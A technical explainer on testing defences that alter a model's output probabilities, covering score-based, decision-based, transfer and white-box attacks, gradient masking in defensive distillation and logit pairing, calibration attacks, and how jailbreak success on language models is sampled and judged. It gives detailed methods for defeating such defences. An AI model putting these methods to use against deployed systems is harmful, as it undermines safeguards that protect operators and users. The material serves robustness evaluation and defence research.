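# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of defences that change a model's output probabilities

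## What models return, how defences change it, and what attacks read

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or safe output when somebody has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. For example, a classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to a person, which researchers call an adversarial example. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and then comply with a reworded version, called a jailbreak. Evaluators measure robustness by running an attack on many inputs and counting how often it works.

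Nearly every attack is a search guided by a signal, a number that improves as the attacker gets closer to succeeding. For most attacks, that number comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. An output-reshaping defence changes the probabilities a model returns or samples from. Many such defences need no retraining and leave ordinary users' answers almost unchanged, but they are awkward to evaluate because the evaluator's own attack depends on the signal the defence has altered.

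### From logits to probabilities

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The same logits produce very different probabilities at different temperatures:

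| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 0.071 |

A low temperature sharpens the probabilities and a high one flattens them. An infinite temperature makes all classes equally likely, and a temperature of zero gives the top class all the probability (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*). Cat comes first in every row. At a temperature of 0.1, the dog's probability is about two in a billion, so it rounds to zero, although the logits have not changed.

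Some papers multiply the logits by a factor m, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature T = 1/m. Developers also commonly use temperature for a purpose unrelated to attacks. They divide the logits by a constant tuned on held-out data so that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

### The margin loss and the perturbation budget

Most query attacks try to reduce the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For the cat picture, it is 4 − 2 = 2 in logits. If a small change to the picture brings the logits to 3.1, 2.9 and 1, the margin loss falls to 0.2. If a further change brings them to 2.9, 3.1 and 1, the margin loss is −0.2, the classifier outputs "dog", and the attack has succeeded.

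An attacker who sees only probabilities can compute the same difference from them. It has the same sign as the logit difference, because softmax keeps the order of the classes, but its size depends on the temperature, as the last column of the table shows. Definitions vary a little between papers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the second-largest probability from the largest. This difference is never negative, so an evaluator who uses it has to check the predicted label to tell whether an attack has succeeded.

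An attack on an image also needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget such as "within 8/255". An image file stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0. Researchers write this limit as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Other norms limit the overall length of the change (ℓ2) or the number of altered pixels (ℓ0).

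Budgets differ from paper to paper. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses 12.75/255 on the same images. A larger budget makes an attack easier, so the success rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

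Attacks that query the model also have a query budget, which limits how many times they may query it for one input. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds within its budgets, and many papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that count, if a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 38 of those, the success rate is 40%. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, which is 57% in this example.

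### Four families of attack

An attacker's search method depends on what the attacker can observe. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of a loss, which gives, for each colour value in the image, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method moves each value one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with small steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. Evaluators usually rank white-box attacks as the strongest because a single gradient covers every colour value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. However, the gradient can stop being useful for finding adversarial inputs even when they exist, which researchers call gradient masking.

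Score-based attackers don't have access to the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines them as attackers who obtain the model's confidence scores or logits by querying it. They search for adversarial inputs in one of two ways.

Some estimate the gradient from finite differences. The attacker draws a random direction u, moves the image a small distance μ along it, and compares the two losses:

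g = (L(x + μu) − L(x)) / μ × u

If moving 0.01 along u lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.97, the slope along u is −3 and the attacker should move further in that direction. One direction gives a poor estimate, so the attacker averages over many, using one more query for each.

Others use random search, which doesn't use gradients. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes at the full budget. In each round it picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside the square up or down as far as the budget allows, and queries the model. It keeps the square only if the margin loss is lower than the best so far. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the search stops as soon as the model misclassifies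 the image. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on every image against an undefended network on CIFAR-10, after 115 queries on average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their attack as unaffected by gradient masking, since it uses no local gradient. This holds when a model's gradients are useless but its scores still track the true margin. Avoiding gradients does not protect the attack against a service that falsifies its scores. Both search methods rely on the difference between two returned losses, which was 0.03 in the example above. A defence that shifts the returned values by more than that can reverse the sign of the difference, so that the attacker moves in the wrong direction or discards a useful change.

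A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, so it cannot search by following a falling loss. Instead, it starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this search using directions d in which every colour value goes either up or down by the same amount. It defines the radius g(d) as the smallest distance along d at which the label changes to the one the attacker wants. The attack succeeds once it finds a direction with g(d) no larger than the perturbation budget.

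Finding a starting point can be hard in a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label (an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Yuan and colleagues found that directions taken from an image of the desired class reached the desired label 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from a random image of another class.

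Labels carry less information than scores, so attacks that see only labels need more queries. In 2022, Chen and colleagues put the number in the thousands, compared with dozens for score-based attacks. It has probably fallen since then, given that Yuan and colleagues test budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries.

Transfer attackers read nothing from the target while they build the attack. They run a white-box attack on a surrogate, a different model whose weights they have, and try the result on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) requires zero queries to the target during attack generation. How well this works depends on the pair of models and on the method. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which the repeated fast gradient sign method fooled its own surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same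 images fooled another convolutional network, VGG-16, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. A newer method, GRA, reached 84.6% and 46.3% on those two targets, so a weak transfer attack provides little evidence about the target's robustness.

The families overlap somewhat. NIST notes that some attackers train the surrogate on scores they get by querying the target. Such a surrogate learns from the scores the defence returns, so it is only partly independent of the defence.

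### What a language model returns

A language model also computes logits and applies softmax, but over tokens, the short pieces of text that make up its reply. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature parameter has sharpened or flattened them, and often from only the most probable tokens.

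A prompt can therefore have many answers, unlike an image, which has one label. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, describe the output as a distribution over whole replies, from which a single sample shows only one. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply 5% of the time, a test with one sample will most likely record the model as safe, while a test with twenty samples has a 64% chance of catching at least one failure. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that the observed success rate does rise with the number of replies sampled. Evaluators can score a prompt by the average over its replies, which measures typical behaviour, or by the worst reply, which measures the most harmful behaviour sampled. Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the variation. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared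 Representations* (2025) reports that two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying replies at that setting.

There is no correct label to compare a reply with, so someone must then decide whether it is harmful. Usually another model, called a judge, does this. Judges work in different ways, and the same reply can pass one and fail another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) covers one judge that is a classifier trained for the task, one that prompts a general model for a single overall verdict, and one that counts a success only when three separate criteria hold.

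*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) defines a jailbreak for a given model, prompt and decoding strategy. A jailbreak exists if a response that the judge counts as one occurs with at least a stated likelihood. The paper also found that small changes in decoding settings can greatly alter measured safety. When a defence acts on decoding, these settings are therefore part of the system under test, and an evaluator has to report them.

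### Four ways to reshape the output

Output-reshaping defences fall into four kinds according to where the change comes from.

- Training that sharpens or flattens scores: the developer changes the training procedure, for instance its softmax temperature, so that the finished model gives more extreme or more even scores than it otherwise would.
- Fixed rewriting of returned scores: a module placed after the model replaces the true scores by an unchanging rule, as in the defence of Chen and colleagues, which makes the margin loss appear to rise over short stretches where it is really falling.
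- Randomised scores: the service adds fresh noise to each query's computation or, as Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by a new random factor every time.
- Shifted token probabilities: the decoder of a language model raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens before it samples, as in SafeDecoding, which *DoubtProbe* (2026) lists among defences that work by token-level adjustment.

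Several of these defences never change the top class, so a decision-based attacker sees the same labels as before, as their designers often acknowledge. Chen and colleagues write that rewriting scores does not improve worst-case robustness, meaning robustness to the worst input within the perturbation budget. They defend the narrower aim of stopping score-based attacks, on the grounds that a real service shows outsiders only its scores and these attacks take less effort. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, accept the same limit for their own rewriting rule, but show that the earlier defence fails even at the narrower aim against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Zhou and Wang found a similar problem with fixed rankings of attacks on language models, where the strongest attack before a defence was not always the strongest afterwards.

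An experiment by Xuan and colleagues shows how far a single attack can mislead. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a softmax temperature of 50, then returned the temperature to 1 and attacked the network with perturbations of up to 8/255. It classified 94.92% of the unaltered images correctly and 93.04% under PGD, where the same network with ordinary training got none right. Under C&W (Carlini and Wagner), another white-box attack, its accuracy fell to 36.13% with the same perturbation budget. The high-temperature training may have made the network somewhat more robust, since the ordinary network scored only 19.19% under C&W, but most of the apparent protection against PGD was not real. Xuan and colleagues themselves say that the network does not withstand targeted attacks. An evaluator who ran only PGD could not have told from the result whether the model had become robust or the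 attack had lost its signal.

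## Deciding what the defence can protect against

Before running any attack, an evaluator should write down whether the defence changes the scores, the predicted label, or both. If it changes the scores but never the label, the evaluator already knows that every adversarial input that worked on the undefended model will still work.

### Keeping the label keeps the adversarial inputs

Let C(x) be the class that the undefended model ranks first for an input x, and let C′(x) be the class that comes first after the defence has changed the scores. Fu and colleagues define an adversarial example of a clean input x₀ as an input within the perturbation budget ε that gets a different label from x₀. For the undefended and the defended model, these inputs form the sets

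A = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and C(x) ≠ C(x₀) }

A′ = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and C′(x) ≠ C′(x₀) }

A label-preserving defence never changes which class ranks first, so C′(x) = C(x) for every x, including x₀. Replacing C′ with C in the second line gives the first line, so A′ = A. The argument does not depend on the scores, so it holds whether the defence changes the temperature, applies a fixed rewriting rule or uses a random scaling factor.

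An attacker who could find every adversarial input would therefore do equally well against both models. If a real attack does worse against the defended model, the defence has only made the search harder. The difference can still be very large. When Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 queries per image and a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.09% on the undefended network but only to 80.59% with their score rewriting. Yet the attack on the undefended network had found an adversarial input for almost every image, and those inputs would also fool the defended network.

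The proof holds only if the defence leaves the labels of attacked inputs unchanged. This is a stricter condition than unchanged accuracy on a test set. Chen and colleagues describe their effect on the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels, as "negligible" rather than zero. Rounding can also break the condition, for instance if a very high temperature makes the two highest probabilities round to the same stored value. The evaluator can check the condition by sending the same clean and adversarial inputs to the model with and without the defence and counting the labels that differ.

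If the condition holds, three things follow:

- A decision-based attack gets the same answer to every query, so with the same random numbers it makes the same queries in the same order and succeeds after the same number. Fu and colleagues write that against such attacks their method "neither helps nor harms defense".
- A transfer attack has the same success rate as before, provided the attacker did not train the surrogate on the service's altered scores.
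- Adversarial inputs found on an undefended copy work on the defended model. An evaluator who has the weights can therefore switch the defence off, run a strong white-box attack and submit the results to the defended version. This is cheap and should come first.

The proof does not cover some output-reshaping defences. Training at an unusual temperature produces different weights, so the decision boundary may move, making the model more or less robust. Adding noise to the input can change the predicted label. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one defence of this kind lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.78% to 91.05%. Changing a language model's temperature does not change its greedy reply, but it does change how often sampling produces every other reply.

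### How an attack works with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first decision-based attack that worked on models in general. The attack tries random moves that bring a misclassified image nearer to the original and keeps a move only if the label stays wrong.

The discarded moves also carry information, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use it. Their attack runs as follows:

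1. The attacker mixes random noise into the original image until the model mislabels it. In a targeted attack, the starting point is an image of the desired class.
2. A binary search finds the boundary between this image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
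3. From the boundary point x, the attacker tries B small random moves δu, with B = 100 in the first round and more later. A move scores φ = +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct again. The average, (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u, estimates the direction that leads deeper into the wrong region.
4. The attacker moves in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and returns to step 2. The next boundary point is usually closer to the original image.

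The 100 labels show which way the boundary faces because, on the boundary, they split between its two sides. Far from it, they would all be the same and the average would be little more than noise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, for a smooth boundary, the expected estimate approaches the true gradient direction as the moves get smaller.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary without estimating a gradient. It considers the same up-or-down directions as GuidedRay, a later attack. It flips the direction's signs across the whole image, then across halves, quarters and smaller blocks. After each flip, it makes one query at the best distance found so far. If the label there is correct, it discards the flip. Otherwise, it uses a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these binary searches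 by comparing two directions at a single distance and choosing the one that fools the model there.

### What labels cost in queries

RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255), and needed 793 queries on average. The median was 344, so a few hard images account for much of the average. It also succeeded on 99.8% of ImageNet images against a ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05 and an average of 574 queries. Square Attack needed 115 queries in the CIFAR-10 test by Dashtbani and colleagues described earlier. The networks and limits differ, so the ratio of about seven between the CIFAR-10 query counts is only a rough guide.

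Average query counts can mislead because they usually include only successful attacks. In the same ImageNet test, HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 750 queries, not much worse than RayS, but it succeeded on only 19.9% of images. Targeted attacks also need many more queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the median change their attack needed on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. After 1,000 queries, the median was 0.023 for untargeted attacks and 0.134 for targeted ones. The targeted attack took about 5,000 queries to reach 0.028.

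The estimate by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier, dozens of queries against thousands, implies a larger gap. They support it with a test on an undefended network, comparing Square Attack with RamBo, a decision-based attack, at 2,500 queries each. This time, the budget limits the overall length of the change (ℓ2):

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under RamBo (labels) | Accuracy under Square Attack (scores) |
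|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% |

At the smallest budget, RamBo fooled the network on no image. Three years earlier, HopSkipJumpAttack had reached a median ℓ2 change of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000 on its CIFAR-10 ResNet. The networks differed, but the gap is large enough that RamBo's result with few queries is a poor guide to other attacks that read labels. The choice of attack also matters in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, where decision-based attacks improved steadily from 2017 to 2022. The best of them, CISA, combines labels with gradients from a surrogate model.

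Attacks that use only the predicted label sometimes succeed where attacks that use gradients or scores fail. Chen and Gu tested a CIFAR-10 network defended with adversarial interpolation training. It kept 75.3% accuracy under PGD and 69.0% under Square Attack, but only 46.9% under RayS with up to 40,000 queries. A network with standard adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples, kept 50.6%, 52.7% and 54.0% under the same three attacks. The first network was therefore far more accurate than the second under PGD but less accurate under RayS. Chen and Gu attribute this to the fact that a loss only approximates closeness to the decision boundary, whereas RayS measures the distance directly.

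### Raising the cost or removing the inputs

Chen and colleagues aim to stop only score-based attacks. They argue that users need confidence scores to know when a model may be wrong, so real services return scores and attackers don't need to rely on labels alone. They add that outsiders don't know which defence a service runs, and that finding out takes queries and manual effort. They place white-box, transfer and decision-based attacks outside their scope, and call the last two unfeasible or inefficient in practice. They also warn that AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, would report an undeservedly high robust accuracy for their defended model. Dashtbani and colleagues say that their random scaling "is not effective against decision-based attacks".

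Researchers in the worst-case tradition assume that the attacker knows the defence, and ask whether adversarial inputs exist. Attackers need to learn how a defence works only once, and an adversarial input keeps working once found. By this standard, a label-preserving defence adds no protection, as the proof shows. Fu and colleagues take an intermediate position, insisting on tests against attackers who adapt, but only those who read scores.

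The argument about the number of queries is legitimate, since an attack that takes a million queries is a smaller threat than one that takes a hundred. But it assumes that attackers don't need to use labels. This is true of an undefended service, whereas misleading scores give attackers a reason to switch to labels. Any service that returns scores also reveals the label, so a label-preserving defence can't force attackers to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, it could raise the number from roughly 100 to roughly 800 at most.

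Whether that increase matters depends on the service. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 793 queries take under half a minute and 10,000 take less than six minutes, so the limit would hardly slow an attacker. They also note that services charge for each query and may treat many similar images as fraud. A service that blocks a user after 200 similar queries would gain real protection from a defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs from 100 to 800, at least while attackers cannot spread their queries over many accounts.

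### Wording a claim that both sides can test

"The defence raises robust accuracy to 80%" is a poor claim because it leaves out the attack and the number of queries. A better claim gives the share of inputs that each attack family breaks, as a function of the number of queries. With invented numbers, it might read: "On 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with changes of at most 8/255 and 2,500 queries, the defence lowers the success rate of Square Attack from 99% to 15%, and of a version adapted to the defence from 99% to 40%. RayS succeeds on 95% with or without the defence. White-box examples made on the undefended copy succeed on 100%." The same figures at 100, 500 and 10,000 queries would show how the success rates change with the number of queries.

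A designer who wants to know how many more queries an attack needs can look at how far the defence moves the curve for each attack family. A critic who wants to know whether adversarial examples still exist can look at the highest success rate that any family reaches, regardless of the number of queries. The curves for attacks that read only labels also serve as a check on the test. If the defence preserves labels, these curves should be the same with and without it, apart from random variation. If they aren't, either the defence changes labels or the test has an error.

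The claim should also specify whether the attacker knows the defence. That knowledge affects score-rewriting defences enough to need separate treatment.

### When confidence is the target

So far, an attack has counted as successful if it changes the label. Some attackers instead want to falsify the confidence and leave the label unchanged. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, point to uses such as medical imaging, where people or other systems act on a model's confidence. A correct diagnosis reported with 40% confidence may send a patient for needless tests, and a wrong diagnosis reported with 99% confidence may go unchecked.

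Four attacks change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. An underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the top class, an overconfidence attack pushes that class's probability towards 1, and a random-confidence attack moves it towards a random value. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong. All four can run on Square Attack with the added rule that the attacker keeps a change only if it improves the objective and the label stays the same.

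Expected calibration error measures the damage by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 images and classifies 60 correctly, the gap for that group is 0.30. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the maximum miscalibration attack raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606 with 73 queries on average. Accuracy stayed at 88.1%, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would not have detected the attack.

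The proof does not apply here, because the attack's success now depends on the scores that the defence changes. Obadinma and colleagues tested the score rewriting of Chen and colleagues against this attack on the same kind of network. The error after the attack was 0.225, compared with 0.643 for ordinary temperature scaling. This is a real difference in what the user receives, but the defended model may be able to produce a larger error, because the attack searched using the rewritten scores.

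The rewriting can also distort confidence when nobody is attacking. Chen and colleagues report that it improves calibration, but Obadinma and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.106 on a vision transformer before any attack, compared with 0.014 for temperature scaling. An evaluator should therefore ask whether anyone relies on the confidence scores. If so, the claim should include calibration with and without an attack alongside the success rates.

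### Which defences affect which attacks

The table covers attacks on the label. "Cost only" means the defence makes adversarial inputs harder to find but does not remove them. "Affected" means the defence can also change which inputs succeed, or how often.

| Defence | White-box | Score-based | Decision-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that sharpens or flattens scores | Affected | Affected | Affected if the boundary moves | Affected if the boundary moves |
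| Fixed rewriting that keeps the label | Cost only; unaffected on an undefended copy | Cost only | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Random scaling that keeps the label | Cost only; unaffected on an undefended copy | Cost only | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Noise that can flip the label | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Shifted token probabilities | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |

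If a defence's noise can flip the label, evaluating it requires a decision-based attack that tolerates noisy labels. HopSkipJumpAttack relies on each label to determine which side of the boundary a point lies on, so a single flipped label can send its binary search to the wrong place. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose labels vary from one query to the next. An evaluator who runs only the original version against such a defence may conclude that the model is robust when the attack failed because of the noise.

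## Attacking models with saturated or rescaled scores

Changing a model's temperature does not change its predicted labels, but it can stop a white-box attack completely. The attacker follows the gradient of a loss, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks to zero when the model is extremely confident. Since 2015, designers of several defences have mistaken the attack's failure for robustness. The attacker can respond by attacking the logits directly, using a loss that does not depend on their scale, or undoing the temperature change before attacking.

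### How the gradient vanishes

Most white-box attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other class i. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes

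Each ∇z is the direction in which changing the image raises that class's logit. The attack moves away from the correct class and towards the others, and weights these directions according to the probabilities. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, the weights are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. A temperature of 0.1 turns the logits into 40, 20 and 10, and the weights for cat and dog shrink to about two billionths in size.

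Small weights would do little harm in exact arithmetic, because PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. A probability closer to 1 than half that distance rounds to exactly 1. This happens once the gap between the top two logits passes about 17, since exp(−17.3) is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With two classes, the stored weights are:

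| Logit gap | Weight on the correct class | Weight on the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the gradient still points towards the wrong class but no longer away from the correct one. At 110, the gradient is zero everywhere, so PGD leaves the image at its starting point and the evaluator records the input as robust, even though the decision boundary has not moved. Zeros can appear at smaller gaps because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by other small numbers on the way to the pixels.

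In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and PGD barely lowered its accuracy. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, the zeros disappeared and PGD worked far better.

Very flat scores cause a milder problem. As the temperature rises, the weights for the cat picture approach −2/3 for cat and 1/3 each for dog and fox. The gradient still has a direction, but it pushes towards fox as hard as towards dog, although dog is closer. Its size also shrinks in inverse proportion to the temperature. Flat scores hinder a score-based attacker more, because at a temperature of 1,000 all three probabilities are 0.33 to two decimals, whether the logit margin is 2 or 0.2.

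If a service returns enough digits, a score-based attacker can undo either distortion by taking logarithms. The difference log pᵢ − log pⱼ equals (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T, which is the logit gap up to a constant factor. This works with a dog probability of 0.000000002 but fails if the service rounds it to 0.0000.

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists others that earlier work found in image models, including exploding gradients, "shattered" gradients and gradients that vary at random.

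### Defensive distillation

The best-known case began with Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. They used it to train a second network of the same size, in four steps:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a high temperature T, for example 100.
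2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Return the temperature to 1 and deploy the second network.

They expected soft labels to keep the network from overfitting its training data. They also pointed out that the derivative of softmax contains a factor of 1/T, which makes the output less sensitive at high temperatures, and argued that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

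To test the idea, they took 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to turn each image into each of the nine wrong classes. Their attack, known as JSMA, uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes those pixels by a large amount. They let it alter at most 112 input values. The success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
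|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (July 2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

Papernot and colleagues measured an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a training temperature of 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother model. However, they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot hold numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so gradients this small suggest rounding instead.

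Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this in the same month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to fit its labels. The division is removed at deployment, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

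Both versions of JSMA then fail. The version that uses the softmax output gets gradients of zero. The version that uses the logits avoids this but weights all logits equally. A rise from −100 to −90 in an unlikely class counts as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the top class, although only the fall affects the prediction. Larger logits make this flaw worse, so switching an attack from probabilities to logits is not always enough.

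They repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking the gradient of the result. They also changed how the attack scores pixels and had it choose one pixel at a time instead of two. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, although they had tuned it for distilled networks.

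A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented the attacks now known as C&W. It compared seven objectives an attacker could minimise. Two of these were the lead of the best other class over the target class, one measured in probabilities and the other in logits. In targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST network, with a random wrong class as the target, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels within their valid range.

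They attacked distilled networks using the logits and succeeded on every image under all three norms. When they varied the training temperature from 1 to 100, it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average change needed to make the network misclassify an MNIST image. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average ℓ∞ change needed from 0.013 to 0.023 (about 3/255 to 6/255), although this is still a small change.

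They also transferred adversarial images from an ordinary network to a distilled one, running the attack until the target class's logit exceeded all others by a margin κ. With κ = 40, nearly all the images also fooled the distilled network, while κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. For unexplained reasons, dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method succeed, so an evaluator should not rely on rescaling alone.

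*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. The underlying mistake is still easy to make. The network from Xuan and colleagues that withstood PGD but not C&W was also trained at a temperature of 50 and then used at a temperature of 1. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by 50 would be an easy first check on such a result.

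### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

Other designers tried to make logits smaller. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added one of three penalties to the training loss:

- Logit squeezing penalises large logits.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training images.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.

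The main result was on ImageNet, where adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks of at most ten steps, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, repeated PGD with other settings. On MNIST, the usual attack takes 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one starting point. They increased this to 200 steps of 50/255, then ran the longer attack from 10,000 random starting points within the perturbation budget. Accuracy fell as follows:

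| Training on MNIST | Usual PGD | Larger and more steps | 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The problem here was a bumpy loss, not rounding. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local peaks where an attack can get stuck. A bumpy loss also hampers attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. Under one such attack, SPSA, the squeezed network kept 54.1% accuracy, more than it kept under PGD with larger steps. Changing the loss function or the temperature would not remove the bumps, so the evaluator also has to vary the step size and use many starting points.

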